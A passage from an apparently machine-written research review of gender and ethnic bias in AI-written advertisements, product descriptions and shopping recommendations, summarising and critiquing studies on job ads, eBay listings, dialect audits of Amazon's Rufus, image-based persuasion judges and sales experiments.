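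The score leaves out feminine wording because the researchers could not find a clear pattern in it, so an advertisement for a nurse could be full of clichés about caring women and still be rated unbiased. Asking GPT-3 for an unbiased text, or mentioning diversity, lowered the average score by only 1.3 per cent, while further training on 127 of the least biased real advertisements lowered it by 41.8 per cent.

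*Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni at the University of Vienna, reports a much larger contrast. Of 836 advertisements written by GPT-4, 78.5 per cent had mainly masculine wording, compared with 15.1 per cent of 839 written by people. The method probably exaggerates the gap. The masculine words included "analytical" and "decisions", which describe what many jobs require. Yanni excluded the heading "Responsibilities:" from the GPT-4 texts to avoid distortion, although the word list treats "responsible" as feminine. The poster also doesn't show that the two sets covered the same jobs.

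*A Corpus-Based Study of Gendered Patterns in English Job-Related Texts* (2025) examines stereotypes by comparing the wording of about 300 machine-written job descriptions with that of as many real ones. The model often used words about leadership and assertiveness for jobs that people associate with men, and words about empathy and cooperation for jobs they associate with women.

Such wording can also affect software that matches people to jobs. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models rated how well a job suited a candidate. Agentic wording lowered women's average rating from 7.53 to 6.72 but did not lower men's. An employer could therefore introduce bias by using one model to write the advertisement and add to it by using another to select candidates.

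People's reactions depend on what changes in the advertisement. In *The Gender of Opportunity*, Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) changed job titles on a German platform from the masculine form, which German traditionally uses for everyone, to a form that includes women. Women's applications for business and management jobs rose by about half, and men's did not fall.

Castilla and Rho, in *The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process*, studied subtler feminine and masculine wording in American job postings. According to the recruitment trade site ERE, they used 296,000 postings and a field experiment with 2,500 job seekers, and found that the wording had no substantial effect on women's application rates. This may be because a word like "analytical" doesn't name a gender outright, as a masculine job title does. If the same is true of shopping, "designed exclusively for men"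 would put off more women than "durable" does.

### Testing the case for tailoring

Advertisers tailor copy to an audience because they expect that audience to respond better to it. The case for tailoring is strongest when a group differs in a way that is relevant to the product. Women live longer than men on average, so a pension company has a reason to tell women to plan for a long retirement, but no comparable fact supports using the slogan "Savings made beautiful" for them.

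A study of tailoring first has to show that the model is reacting to the group and not to a particular phrase. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, using a model that scores how well an advertisement fits a search on a scale from 0 to 1. For an engineering job, the search "Jobs for male" scored 0.60 higher than "Jobs for female". Changing "female" to "women" moved the score by only 0.10, so most of the gap comes from gender.

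Their age results failed the same check. "People aged 22 to 35" scored 0.52 higher than "young adults" for the engineering job, although the phrases describe much the same people. Researchers who tested only one phrase could have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of age. Tests of slogans also need to compare "women", "female customers" and similar phrases in otherwise identical prompts.

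The next step is to show the copy to people, which Yilmaz and Ashqar, Islam and ARF did not do. Showing each group only its own slogan isn't enough. Suppose a bank tests two slogans on both groups and gets these invented results:

| Slogan | Women who click | Men who click |
|---|---|---|
| Written for women | 3% | 2% |
| Written for men | 4% | 4% |

In the full table, women, like men, prefer the second slogan. If the bank had shown women only the first slogan and men only the second, it would have seen click rates of 3 per cent for women and 4 per cent for men, and might have decided that women care less about saving. Tailoring is useful only if each group responds better to its own version than to the other versions or a good general slogan. To tell 3 per cent from 4 reliably, the bank would have to show each slogan to about 5,300 women.

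The bank must also assign the slogans at random, because an advertising platform's software helps decide who sees each one. Keller Center's *Algorithms are Propagating Bias* summarises marketing research in which advertisements that mentioned negative traits reached more women than men, while those that mentioned positive traits reached more men. Ordinary click records therefore reflect both people's preferences and the platform's choices about whom to show each advertisement.

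Even a real difference in clicks may have little to do with gender. Women may respond to a slogan about flexible saving because more of them work part time, in which case the bank could address part-time workers of any gender. ARF advises marketers to build messages around needs and situations instead of gendered personas. The bank could test that advice by adding a third slogan about irregular income. If women click on it as often as on the slogan written for them, the bank doesn't need to mention gender.

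Differences in tone are easier to defend than differences in facts. A bank might reasonably use a warmer slogan for one audience if a fair test supports it. But if only the men's version states the interest rate, women have less information for judging the offer, regardless of how many of them click. Studies of tailored copy should therefore count prices, rates and product details separately from adjectives.

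## Race, ethnicity and religion in machine-written copy

Researchers know much less about ethnic bias in machine-written copy than about gender bias, partly because listing forms rarely have a field for ethnicity. eBay's clothing listings name a gender, and a researcher can change "Boys" to "Girls" in a listing for track pants and compare the results without changing the product. When a listing does name an ethnic group, it usually describes the product, so changing "Mexican" to "French" in a listing for a sauce makes it a listing for a different sauce.

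Mentions of any one group are probably rare too. If one listing in 500 mentioned a particular ethnic group, a researcher would have to search 550,000 listings to find the 1,100 or so mentions needed to detect a gap of five percentage points. That is 11 times the sample Kelly and colleagues analysed for each of eBay's models.

Their expert reviewers did notice a few problems. One description called a statue of Jesus a "perfect gift for any religious individual", which treats Christianity as if it were religion in general. Another said the colour of a shirt "will complement your skin tone", although the model had no information about the reader's skin. That line could be empty flattery, like the claim that a dress fits everyone, or it could reflect an assumption that the reader is light-skinned. There is no estimate of how common such lines are, and the remark about the statue is almost the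 only direct evidence on religion in real machine-written listings.

### Naming the shopper's group

Researchers can get around the missing field by naming a group in the prompt. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recommend ten consumer products, without brand names, to each of 15 groups, which combined five ethnic groups with three genders. For each product, the model wrote two sentences on why the group would need or benefit from it. The researchers collected 15 responses per group, 225 in all, and searched the product names for marked words.

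| Group | Marked words, strongest first |
|---|---|
| Black people | body, oil, hair, beard, lotion, wash, balm, lip, face, conditioner |
| Asian people | cream, bb, tea, sheet, green, facial, masks, rice |
| Middle Eastern people | traditional, air, purifier, perfume, smartphone |
| Latino people | none |
| White people | headphones, noisecanceling, bottle, reusable, smartwatch, water |
| Men | electric, shaver, smartwatch, tracker, maker, coffee, speaker, bluetooth |
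| Women | none |
| Non-binary people | inclusive, reusable, genderneutral, products, bottle, fragrance, comfortable, water, clothing, skincare |

These lists follow the paper's tables. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues mistakenly attribute to women the words that the tables list for White people, and say that men had none.

The lists represent fewer products than they seem to. The six words for White people probably come from three products: noise-cancelling headphones, a reusable water bottle and a smartwatch. "Air" and "purifier" have identical scores, presumably because they always appear together. "Rice", the most obvious cliché in the table, is barely statistically significant (z = 2.003).

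The products for White people are the most revealing because they are things anyone might want, such as headphones or a water bottle. GPT-4o seems to have treated White people as the default shoppers and everyone else as having special needs.

Some of those needs are real, since many Black shoppers want products made for their hair and a shop that never suggested any would serve them badly. The prompt also required the model to explain why each group needed each product, which is hard to do without generalising. But every list had only ten places, so each extra lotion or balm for Black shoppers left less room for the gadgets suggested to White shoppers. Xu and colleagues did not compare the suggestions with what people in each group buy.

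They also trained classifiers to tell the groups apart. Average accuracy was 98 per cent for ethnic groups, 70 per cent for genders and 95 per cent for combinations of the two. Guessing between two groups of equal size would give 50 per cent. The gender figure has a spread of 21 percentage points, so it is probably an average of very different results. The classifier may have separated non-binary people from men easily but women from men poorly, which would fit the marked words. The lower average for gender therefore does not show that GPT-4o is more biased about race than about gender.

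Incomplete masking may also partly explain the 98 per cent. The researchers removed words like "Asian" and "Black", but "cultural" remained and was one of the words that distinguished Latino from White shoppers on another measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence. "Hair", "gel" and "beard" also distinguished Latino shoppers on that measure, although none of these passed the test for marked words.

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Journey Matters?*, gave models more freedom to ignore ethnicity. They collected 2,000 travel plans from each of three open models, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Each plan covered a solo traveller's sightseeing, accommodation or meals in an American city. The requests listed ten randomly chosen details about the trip and the traveller, such as age, budget, season, gender and ethnicity. The researchers did not ask the models to explain why a suggestion suited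 the traveller.

A classifier identified the traveller's ethnic group from the plan 50 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It associated words such as "soul", "Harlem" and "fried" with African American travellers, "Chinatown" and "sushi" with Asian travellers, and "tacos" and "hola" with Hispanic travellers, whom the models sometimes greeted in Spanish even though the request was in English. Plans for White travellers again had few distinctive words. "Burger" was one, but the classifier recognised these plans mostly by the absence of words like "cultural", "Harlem" and "soul".

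A traveller who mentions being Hispanic may want to visit Little Havana, so some of this is arguably good service. But it can also expose one group to more of the models' errors. The models invented restaurants and a bakery named after Ben Caldwell, who actually founded an arts centre in the Leimert Park area of Los Angeles. All 73 of these false listings went to African American travellers. Ren and colleagues see this as a possible sign of ethnic bias in the models' errors. The pattern looks more like one error repeated many times, which reached only one group because the models steered that group towards Leimert Park. A shop that steers a group towards certain goods could likewise expose that group to most of the mistakes about those goods.

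### Products and food that models link to a group

Sagae and colleagues started with products instead of shoppers. They searched Amazon using the names of 13 identity groups: African, Asian, Native American, Latino, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. They typically searched for "unique products" for one of these groups, then had Llama 3.2 11B describe the products that came up.

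The prompt given to Llama did not include the group's name, so any gap between groups may come from the products or the sellers' text, as with the sexually explicit wording for women's products. The products for each group came from Amazon's search results. If a search for Muslim people returned prayer mats and one for Mexican people returned hot sauce, the descriptions would differ even if Llama treated both groups alike.

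To summarise the gaps, the researchers used a measure called cohort disparity, where a cohort is a set of descriptions that share an identity group, a product category or an adjective. For toxicity, it works like this:

cohort disparity = average score of the most toxic cohort ÷ average score of the least toxic cohort

The disparity between product categories was almost 22, with sexual wellness at the top and appliances at the bottom. Between adjectives it was 1.0, meaning no gap. The paper gives an average disparity of 12.02. If that is a simple average of the three figures, the disparity between identity groups was about 13.

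The ratio of 13 is less alarming than it sounds because the average toxicity score for all the descriptions was only 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. With scores this low, a single description can change the result. If a group had 500 descriptions that each scored 0.0005, raising one of them to 0.6458, the highest score in the study, would more than triple the group's average. Comparing only the highest and lowest of more than a dozen groups also exaggerates the gap, since some groups will score higher than others by chance. The researchers also report cohort disparity for accuracy, with values from 0.0004 to 0.0018. The formula for accuracy must have been different, because dividing two nearly equal scores gives about 1.

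Toxicity is also the wrong measure for polite stereotypes. A description that calls a sauce "exotic" contains no insult and would probably score close to zero. A better test would have a model describe the same hand cream for different groups of buyers, then compare the wording of the descriptions as well as their toxicity.

Polite stereotypes are common in writing about food. *Othering and Low Status Framing of Immigrant Cuisines in US Restaurant Reviews* (Luo, Gligorić and Jurafsky, 2023) analysed 2.1 million Yelp reviews and 58,000 reviews of imaginary restaurants that GPT-3.5 wrote. The study counted only adjectives that described the food, staff or venue, so "stinky" counted when it described a restaurant but not when it was part of the dish name "stinky tofu". For the Yelp reviews, it also controlled for price, star rating and the neighbourhood's income and racial diversity.

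Yelp reviewers were more likely to describe food as exotic when it was Asian or Latin American than when it was American. They also wrote more about low prices and cleanliness, and less about luxury, when reviewing Asian and Latin American restaurants than when reviewing European ones. The gaps in luxury and cost remained among the most expensive restaurants. GPT-3.5's text showed much of the same pattern. It used words like "exotic" more for Asian and Latin American restaurants than for American ones, but it didn't use them more for European restaurants than for American ones. It also tended to present European food as higher in status, and it associated Latin American food with words like "vibrant" and "festive".

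The pattern was different for "authentic" and similar words, which GPT-3.5 used about equally for the three immigrant cuisines (European, Asian and Latin American) and less for American food. So the difference was between foreign and American food, not between White people's food and everyone else's.

Restaurant reviews are only a rough guide to product copy. Sellers would not call their own food dirty, so complaints about hygiene are unlikely to carry over, but compliments easily could. "Authentic" may be true, and many sellers of imported food would choose it themselves. "Exotic" is harder to defend because it assumes that the buyer comes from outside the culture, which is wrong for a Korean family buying kimchi. On Yelp, words about authenticity were more common where fewer Asian or Hispanic people lived, which suggests that outsiders use them most.

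Kelly and colleagues suggest checking for a less visible bias, in which a model describes food and kitchen utensils from some cultures in less detail than those from others. A shop could measure this by counting the concrete facts in each description, if it gives the model equally detailed inputs.

### Clues from a shopper's country or dialect

A shopper who never mentions ethnicity may still reveal their country or how they speak. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (*Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, 2024) tested how four models responded to countries and to local brands. They told each model about one friend in a rich country and one in a poor country, and asked whether to give each friend a luxury or a non-luxury brand. GPT-4o chose luxury for 99 per cent of the friends in rich countries and 2 per cent of those in poor ones. Llama 3 8B gave almost the same answers, and Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B also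 showed large gaps.

The friends' own budgets should not have mattered, because these were gifts. But the question paired a rich country with a poor one and offered only two labels, so the models may have matched one label to each country, even though the prompt allowed the same answer for both friends. Asking about one friend at a time would have been fairer.

In another test, the models filled in blanks in sentences about global and local brands. The researchers measured the link between global brands and positive words with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. When GPT-4o's sentences used only the words "global brand" or "local brand", tau was 0.39 for choosing a word to fit the brand and 0.57 for choosing a brand to fit the word. When the sentences named real brands, the figures fell to 0.14 and 0.06. The bias seems to be tied mainly to the phrase "local brand"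 and less to particular companies. A small maker who uses that phrase in a listing might get less flattering copy, though nobody appears to have tested this.

Naming the shopper's country often reversed the preference. When the prompt began with "I'm from" and a country, and both brands cost the same, GPT-4o, Llama and Mistral chose the local brand in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. Gemma did so in only 23 per cent. The product mattered too, since GPT-4o almost always chose the global brand for electronics. The results from Kamruzzaman and colleagues therefore don't support a simple rule that models prefer Western or global goods. Country is also a poor substitute for ethnicity, because most countries have several ethnic groups.

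Dialect can affect how well a shopping tool works. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested Rufus, Amazon's chatbot for shoppers, with questions that had the same meaning but were written in different English dialects. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minoritised dialects, those whose speakers have less power or status, and typos made the problem worse. A poor answer can matter more to shoppers than the tone of a slogan because it leaves them knowing less about what they are buying.

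Harvey and colleagues generated their questions from grammatical features that linguists have documented. Earlier studies often used tweets in African American English and paid workers' "translations" of them. The workers corrected punctuation and removed emoticons, as instructed, but often also deleted swear words, against their instructions. A model might therefore respond worse to the original tweets because of the swearing rather than the dialect. Generated questions avoid this problem, but they may not match how speakers of a dialect type when they shop.

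Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*, tested whether dialect also changes what models recommend. They asked models to pick 20 restaurants from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American ones. The questions were in Southern American English, Indian English or a mixture of Hindi and English. Llama 3.1 70B picked on average 5.9 more Indian restaurants when asked in the Hindi-English mixture than in Southern American English, and 3.8 more when asked in Indian English. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were the least sensitive to dialect.

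The researchers repeated the test with Walmart products in seven categories. For mixed-language questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose more sports, home, clothing and exercise products and fewer beauty and personal care products. Other models' choices changed in different ways, and the results showed no clear stereotype. A shopper who mixes Hindi and English may well enjoy Indian food, but has no obvious reason to want more exercise equipment.

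The wording of the questions may explain some of these differences. ChatGPT produced the mixed-language versions, and in one printed example "I'm hungry" became "I'm dying of hunger". Venkateswaran and colleagues checked the translations by hand, but a more dramatic or casual question could lead to different recommendations in any language.

Sellers also write in different dialects. If a listing tool that works from typed text handled some dialects less well, as Rufus apparently does, sellers who use those dialects would get poorer copy for the same goods. That would be an ethnic bias even if the descriptions never mentioned an ethnic group. To test for it, a researcher could enter the same product details in several dialects and count the errors and missing facts in the resulting copy.

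### Slurs from translation software

Machine translation has put a racial slur on at least one product. In 2007, a family near Toronto found labels on a new sofa set that gave its colour as a slur for Black people followed by "brown". The Register's *Chinese translation software blamed in racist sofa outrage* (2007) reports that their seven-year-old daughter saw the label first and asked her mother what colour it meant.

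According to Snopes' *Racist Product Color Descriptions* (2007), the Chinese software company Kingsoft admitted that its translation program was at fault. An older version produced the phrase when someone typed the Chinese characters for "dark brown". Kingsoft had taken the program's vocabulary from a Chinese-English dictionary. The phrase had once been an ordinary colour name in English, and a British magazine used it to describe cloth in 1915. Neither the furniture shop nor its supplier had noticed the labels.

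The same phrase has since appeared in online listings, but it is not clear that translation was to blame. Fortune (2017) reported that Walmart apologised for a wig cap with the slur in its colour name, and Fortune (2018) reported a similar apology from Groupon over women's boots. Outside sellers supplied the wording in both cases, and they could have copied it from a manufacturer, translated it with software or written it themselves.

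Translation software also made errors when Amazon opened its Swedish shop, though the reported ones were vulgar, not racist. According to the American Translators Association's *Amazon Bungles Its Launch in Sweden*, the software appears to have mistranslated English words with several meanings. It translated "rape", the plant, as the Swedish word for the crime.

A modern language model is less likely to make these mistakes because it interprets each word in context. The eBay annotators found no hate speech, but they read only descriptions from English-language listings. Translated copy carries an extra risk because the seller who is supposed to check it often cannot read the language and so would not notice an insult.

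### The same advertisement with a different person

The image-reading models in *The Face of Persuasion* favoured White people when they chose the more persuasive of two advertisements that differed only in the central person, whom GPT-4.1 had edited. Each of the six racial groups would get about 16.7 per cent of the wins if race made no difference.

White people got 27.4 per cent of the wins when GPT-4o was the judge, 22.0 per cent with QwenVL and 18.5 per cent with InternVL. These shares understate the bias, because a group cannot win a comparison it isn't in. If the researchers compared every pair of groups equally often, a group that won all its comparisons would get only a third of all the wins. On that assumption, GPT-4o chose the White person in about 82 per cent of the comparisons that included one, QwenVL in 66 per cent and InternVL in 55 per cent.

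The method may have favoured White people. The printed editing instruction was to replace "the white person" with someone of another race, so the White versions were apparently the originals and the others were edited copies. If editing left small flaws, a judge could have preferred the originals for their quality. Replacing some of the White people with other White people would have tested this.

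The results for gender were less consistent. GPT-4o and InternVL chose women more often, while QwenVL chose men more often. The models often gave stereotyped reasons, choosing women for elegance and men for strength.

The researchers also had models judge the advertisements from written descriptions, without seeing the images, and report that these models were less biased in favour of White people. The figures for this test are unreliable because they do not add up to 100 per cent for any model, and four of GPT-4o's figures reappear in the same order for another model, under different racial groups. The table probably contains a copying error, so it is weak evidence that using text alone would remove the preference.

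The text given to an image generator affected who appeared in its advertisements. When AuraFlow worked from short advertising messages, about 70 per cent of the people it showed looked White, according to software that guesses race from faces. The share in a collection of real advertisements was 73 per cent. When Llama 3 first expanded the messages into detailed descriptions, AuraFlow's share fell to 43 per cent. A language model can therefore make advertising more varied as well as less, although the people shown can still appear in stereotyped roles.

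### Race and gender together

Most of these studies test race and gender separately, which can hide a bias that affects only certain combinations. Suppose a model adds a call to action to these shares of its descriptions, with invented figures:

| | For Black shoppers | For White shoppers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% | 30% |
| Men | 30% | 10% |

If the four groups have the same number of descriptions, the average is 20 per cent for Black shoppers, White shoppers, women and men. Separate checks for race and gender would show no gap, even though Black women see a third as many calls to action as White women.

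Xu and colleagues collected responses for every combination of race and gender. In the one example they print, the classifier associated Asian women with words like "sunscreen", "mask" and "facial", and White men with "headphones", "speaker" and "planner". But that comparison changes race and gender at once, so it cannot show whether the skincare words came from "Asian", "woman" or the combination. Comparing Asian women with both Asian men and White women, as Cheng and colleagues did for imaginary people, would help separate these effects. With 15 responses for each combination, though, the study could detect only large differences.

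The searches by Sagae and colleagues named either women or an ethnic group, never both, so their data include no separate set of products for Latina or Muslim women. Ren and colleagues' data are better suited to studying gender and ethnicity together, because they assigned both at random across 6,000 travel plans, giving about 500 plans for each of the 12 combinations. They analysed ethnicity and gender separately, but the same plans could show whether, for example, the models planned trips to different places for Black women than for Black men or White women.

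## Effects on shoppers and sellers

Most research on biased copy examines only the text. The text can cost someone money only if a search or advertising system shows it and a shopper reads it and reacts by buying something different, paying a different price or leaving. Researchers have studied each of these steps, but usually separately and mostly with human-written text. No study appears to have followed biased AI-written copy from the model to a sale.

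### How shoppers react to labels

In 2012 the pen company Bic launched a pastel range called "For Her". According to the business magazine Acumen, women left sarcastic reviews on Amazon, including one from a customer grateful for a pen that her "gentle baby hands" could use. Mockery doesn't always reduce sales, because some people who mock a product still buy it.

In *Calculators for Women*, Kim, Barasz and colleagues (2023) tested whether gender labels change what people choose. In one experiment, participants picked a purple or a green calculator to solve maths problems. Without labels, 51 per cent of the women took the purple one. When the purple calculator was labelled "for women" and the green one "for men", 24 per cent did. Acumen, which reports these figures, doesn't give the number of participants, but a drop this large would be statistically significant with about 25 women in each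 group.

The researchers attribute the drop to "categorization threat", the feeling of being reduced to a single category against one's will. UVA Darden School of Business' *Identity-Based Alienation*, a summary from the university where one of the researchers works, adds that the effect was strongest among people who felt that society marginalised their group. The maths problems may have strengthened the effect, because offering women a separate calculator can seem to imply that they are bad at arithmetic. The women were also choosing a tool for a short task, which is a weaker test than spending their own money.

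The same result casts some doubt on the idea that copy addressed to men drives women away. With the labels on, 76 per cent of the women took the calculator "for men". In real shopping, 45 per cent of married women buy men's deodorant on trips without their husbands, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2022). Many of them are presumably buying it for their husbands, but they evidently know what is on the men's shelf. A father who reads that track pants are for adventurous boys may therefore still buy them for his daughter. None of these studies examined whether she would want to wear them if she read the description.

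Kim and colleagues found similar reactions to labels that named an ethnic group. Asian consumers who saw a ginger and garlic cooking oil labelled "for Asians" were significantly less interested in it than those who saw no label, but the label "for Asians and food lovers" did not have this effect. According to UVA Darden School of Business, people who saw the broader label or no label were also more likely to feel welcome and safe in the shop. The opposite happened with a shampoo for Black women. Its label said that it contained no sulphates, which suited their hair, and naming Black women on the label made them more likely to buy it.

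On this evidence, "designed for women" should do little harm on a shoe with a women's fit and more on a hat. People wrote all the labels in these experiments, but shoppers have no obvious reason to mind a label less because a machine wrote it. The length of the text may matter more than who wrote it, since shoppers would easily notice a label on a calculator but may not read "designed for women" in the middle of a product description.

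Gendered branding can also attract buyers. *Is Eco-Friendly Unmanly?* (2016) found that using masculine rather than conventional green branding could influence men's willingness to act in environmentally friendly ways. The researchers argue that people associate green behavior with femininity, and that some men avoid such behavior to protect their masculinity. A seller of reusable shopping bags might therefore gain male customers by using masculine copy, even if that copy reinforced the stereotype that had put them off.

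That result is a reason to doubt broad claims that stereotypes are bad for business. Esade's *Calculators for women?* concludes from the work of Kim and colleagues that stereotypes bring brands "few benefits". Esade is a business school, and one of its professors co-wrote the research, which covered a handful of products and messages. Industry claims that inclusive advertising sells more need the same scrutiny, particularly when advertisers, agencies or campaign groups paid for the research. A brand that runs inclusive campaigns may also have a larger budget, better products or younger customers than one that doesn't, so comparing their sales cannot isolate the effect of the advertising.

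### From customer reviews to product choices

Mishra, Mishra and Rathee (2019), in *Examining the Presence of Gender Bias in Customer Reviews Using Word Embedding*, tried to connect bias in text to what people choose. They trained embeddings on 7.9 million Amazon reviews of film DVDs and 3.4 million Yelp reviews of restaurants, all written before companies used language models to write for shoppers. They then ran four WEAT-style association tests on each set. The tests compared how close male and female names, and words like "he" and "she", were to career or family words and to flattering or unflattering traits.

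Seven of the eight tests found a significant bias, all except the Yelp test of gendered words with career and family. For names and traits, the effect size was 1.69 on Amazon and 1.56 on Yelp, with male names closer to words like "sensible" and "industrious" and female names closer to words like "impulsive" and "fickle". Film reviews mostly describe characters and actors, so the Amazon result may reflect how films portray women more than what reviewers think of female shoppers.

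To test whether this could affect people's choices, Mishra and colleagues asked 60 people which products they would recommend to different types of consumer, such as impulsive or sensible ones. They used the answers to make six pairs of equally priced products. For example, they paired expensive chocolates ("impulsive") with discount ones ("sensible"), a selfie stick ("vain") with a language course ("determined"), and a luxurious pillow ("lazy") with a tool box ("industrious").

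The main experiment split 341 participants into three groups. One group saw the product pairs without any recommendation. The other two first gave their gender and were told that an algorithm had learned their unique preferences. They then saw an arrow pointing to one product in each pair, but they could ignore it. The arrow always pointed to the product with the flattering trait for one group and to the product with the unflattering trait for the other. The table gives the share of choices that went to the product with the flattering trait.

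| | No recommendation | Arrow on the flattering product | Arrow on the unflattering product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 58.7% | 61.8% | 41.7% |
| Men | 54.1% | 63.8% | 54.2% |

The arrow on the unflattering product shifted women's choices by 17 percentage points and barely affected men's. The arrow on the flattering product shifted men's choices by almost 10 points. Both changes were statistically significant. These figures suggest that if a shop's software learned from reviews that women are impulsive and based its recommendations on that, many women would follow them.

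This result is conditional, because the researchers placed the arrows themselves and did not test what a real system would recommend to women. They changed only the arrow and not the description, so the experiment shows the effect of a biased recommendation rather than of biased wording. Marketing copy would probably have less influence, because it is not presented as based on knowledge of the reader's unique preferences.

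It is also unclear whether the women who followed the arrow were worse off. In one pair, the "certain" product was a bond fund with a guaranteed return of 3 per cent, and the "risky" one was a stock fund with an even chance of returning 6 per cent or nothing, so the average return was the same. In another, people chose between an easel and business pens. Someone who chose the pens may have missed a chance to take up a hobby, but lost nothing else.

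### What shoppers pay

Wording could raise prices if it persuaded shoppers to buy only the version for their own gender. According to the Cato Institute brief, where social pressure leads people to buy products that match their gender, a company could separate its customers by adding gender labels or colour cues, and then charge each group differently. Copy that says "for her" would be a very cheap way to separate them.

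The evidence on personal care products does not show that women's products generally cost more. *Gender-Based Pricing in Consumer Packaged Goods* (2023) used American sales data from grocery shops, drugstores and other retailers. Women's products cost more in some categories, such as deodorant, and less in others, such as razors. When the researchers compared products with similar ingredients, the women's version was cheaper in three of five categories. The study did not measure the effect of the wording on the packet, so it cannot rule out that labels raise prices for some products. However, a claim that gendered copy makes women pay more would need evidence for the specific product.

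### Whether machine-written descriptions sell more

The best evidence on sales comes from experiments that a large international shopping platform ran with its customers. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) report them in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* without naming the platform, and disclose that two of the five researchers consulted for it and a third worked for it. In December 2023 the platform had a model write descriptions in five languages for about 45,000 randomly selected products. Nearly 4.8 million shoppers opened these products' pages during the experiment. Half saw the pages unchanged, and the other half also saw the model's description above any text a person had written.

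Sales per shopper rose by 2.1 per cent, or about one cent. The share of shoppers who bought something rose by 1.3 per cent, from a base of roughly 4.4 per cent, and buyers did not spend significantly more each.

Nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no descriptive text, which seems to explain the gain. In the English-language part of the experiment, adding AI-written text raised sales by 6.5 per cent for products whose original description had fewer than 50 words, but did not significantly raise sales for products with longer descriptions. Fang and colleagues cannot separate the effect of information from that of persuasion, but this pattern suggests that information mattered more, because persuasive language should also have helped the products with longer descriptions.

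This suggests that biased copy costs sellers more when it leaves out facts than when it differs only in tone. A model that left the fabric and measurements out of descriptions of girls' clothes could plausibly reduce sales of those clothes by a few per cent. Calling the girls' jeans "flattering" and the boys' "tough" would probably affect sales less, even if it did more to spread a stereotype.

Fang and colleagues did not examine the descriptions for bias. They also did not break down the results by gender, although they had the platform's guess at each shopper's gender and used it to check that the two halves were comparable. They compared shoppers by experience, and found that the platform's AI tools generally increased sales more among people who had bought less on the site before. If biased descriptions do influence shoppers, these less experienced customers may be affected most.

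In the experiment, returns fell by 3.9 per cent among buyers who had seen the AI-written text, which suggests indirectly that the descriptions didn't generally mislead people into bad purchases. Particular phrases could still mislead shoppers without showing up in that average. A shopper who believes that a medium dress suits "all shapes and sizes" may well have to return it. A clothes shop could check for this by comparing return rates for similar dresses with and without the phrase.

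None of these experiments tested language about size or appearance, so they can't show whether such language makes women feel worse about their bodies or less inclined to buy. Return rates would not reveal that harm either, since they exclude women who feel a dress isn't meant for them and don't buy it.

### What the gap in calls to action could be worth

The gap that Kelly and colleagues found in GPT-3.5's calls to action (27.0 per cent for men's products, 21.5 for women's) matters for sales only if a phrase like "order today" changes the chance of a purchase, and nobody has measured that for these listings. The calculation itself is simple:

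difference in sales = shoppers × usual purchase rate × effect of a call to action × (0.270 − 0.215)

Suppose a million shoppers look at men's clothes and another million at women's, and 4.4 per cent of each group would buy without any call to action. The purchase rate comes from the experiment by Fang and colleagues, and the effects in the first column are assumptions.

| Assumed effect of a call to action on purchases | Extra sales of men's clothes | Difference relative to sales of women's clothes |
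|---|---|---|
| 1.3% more | 31 | 0.07% |
| 10% more | 242 | 0.54% |
| 5% fewer | −121 | −0.28% |

The first row is based on the generous assumption that a single phrase has as much effect as the whole machine-written description did on the other platform. Even then, the gap would be 31 sales out of about 44,000. A call to action would have to increase purchases by about 19 per cent to create a 1 per cent difference between men's and women's clothes. In the last row, the phrase annoys shoppers, and sellers of men's clothes lose out.

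All three rows also depend on the assumption that the phrase works equally well on both groups of shoppers. Instead of relying on these assumptions, the platform could add "order today" to a random half of its descriptions and compare sales with the other half.

### Women and men selling the same goods

Women earned less than men for identical goods on eBay well before sellers had language models. In *How Many Cents on the Dollar?*, Kricheli-Katz and Regev analysed auctions of popular products by private American sellers from 2009 to 2012. Their main price comparison of about 615,000 auctions matched sellers of the same product in the same condition and adjusted for reputation, experience, starting price, pictures and the date of sale.

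Female sellers received 0.89 fewer bids than men on average. They earned about 80 cents for every dollar men earned on new goods, and about 97 cents on used goods. The gap was especially large for new video games. Women had slightly better reputations than men, so poor service is unlikely to explain the gap. However, ICv2 reports that women got higher prices than men for toys and pet products.

eBay does not tell buyers a seller's gender, but they can often guess it from the username or the other things the seller has on offer. Kricheli-Katz and Regev asked 400 people to identify the gender of real sellers. They were right in 56 per cent of cases and wrong in 9 per cent, and in the rest they couldn't tell.

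The researchers also asked 116 people how much they would pay for a $100 Amazon gift card. Those told that the seller was called Alison offered $83.34 on average, and those told that it was Brad offered $87.42. The gap was similar on eBay, where women got 6.8 per cent less than men for gift cards. A gift card's value doesn't depend on its condition, so these two results may be a better guide to the effect of gender alone than the 20-cent gap for new goods generally.

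The study provides limited evidence that the wording of the listings caused the price gap. Software scored how positive each listing's title and subtitle were, and adjusting for this score hardly changed the gap. But the score measures only positive and negative tone, so it misses other differences, such as whether a title gives the model number. The researchers also did not score the longer descriptions for tone.

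Machine-written descriptions could narrow any part of the gap that comes from wording, because everyone would get text from the same model. They would do little about the part that comes from usernames and the other items on sale. They could also widen the gap if the model wrote worse copy from the way some women phrase their titles, as the experiments with hedged and expressive requests suggest it might. eBay has the records to compare the prices that women and men received before and after it introduced the tool, but no such comparison seems to have been published. The figures from 2009 to 2012 show only a disadvantage that existed without AI.

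### Whose copy gets seen

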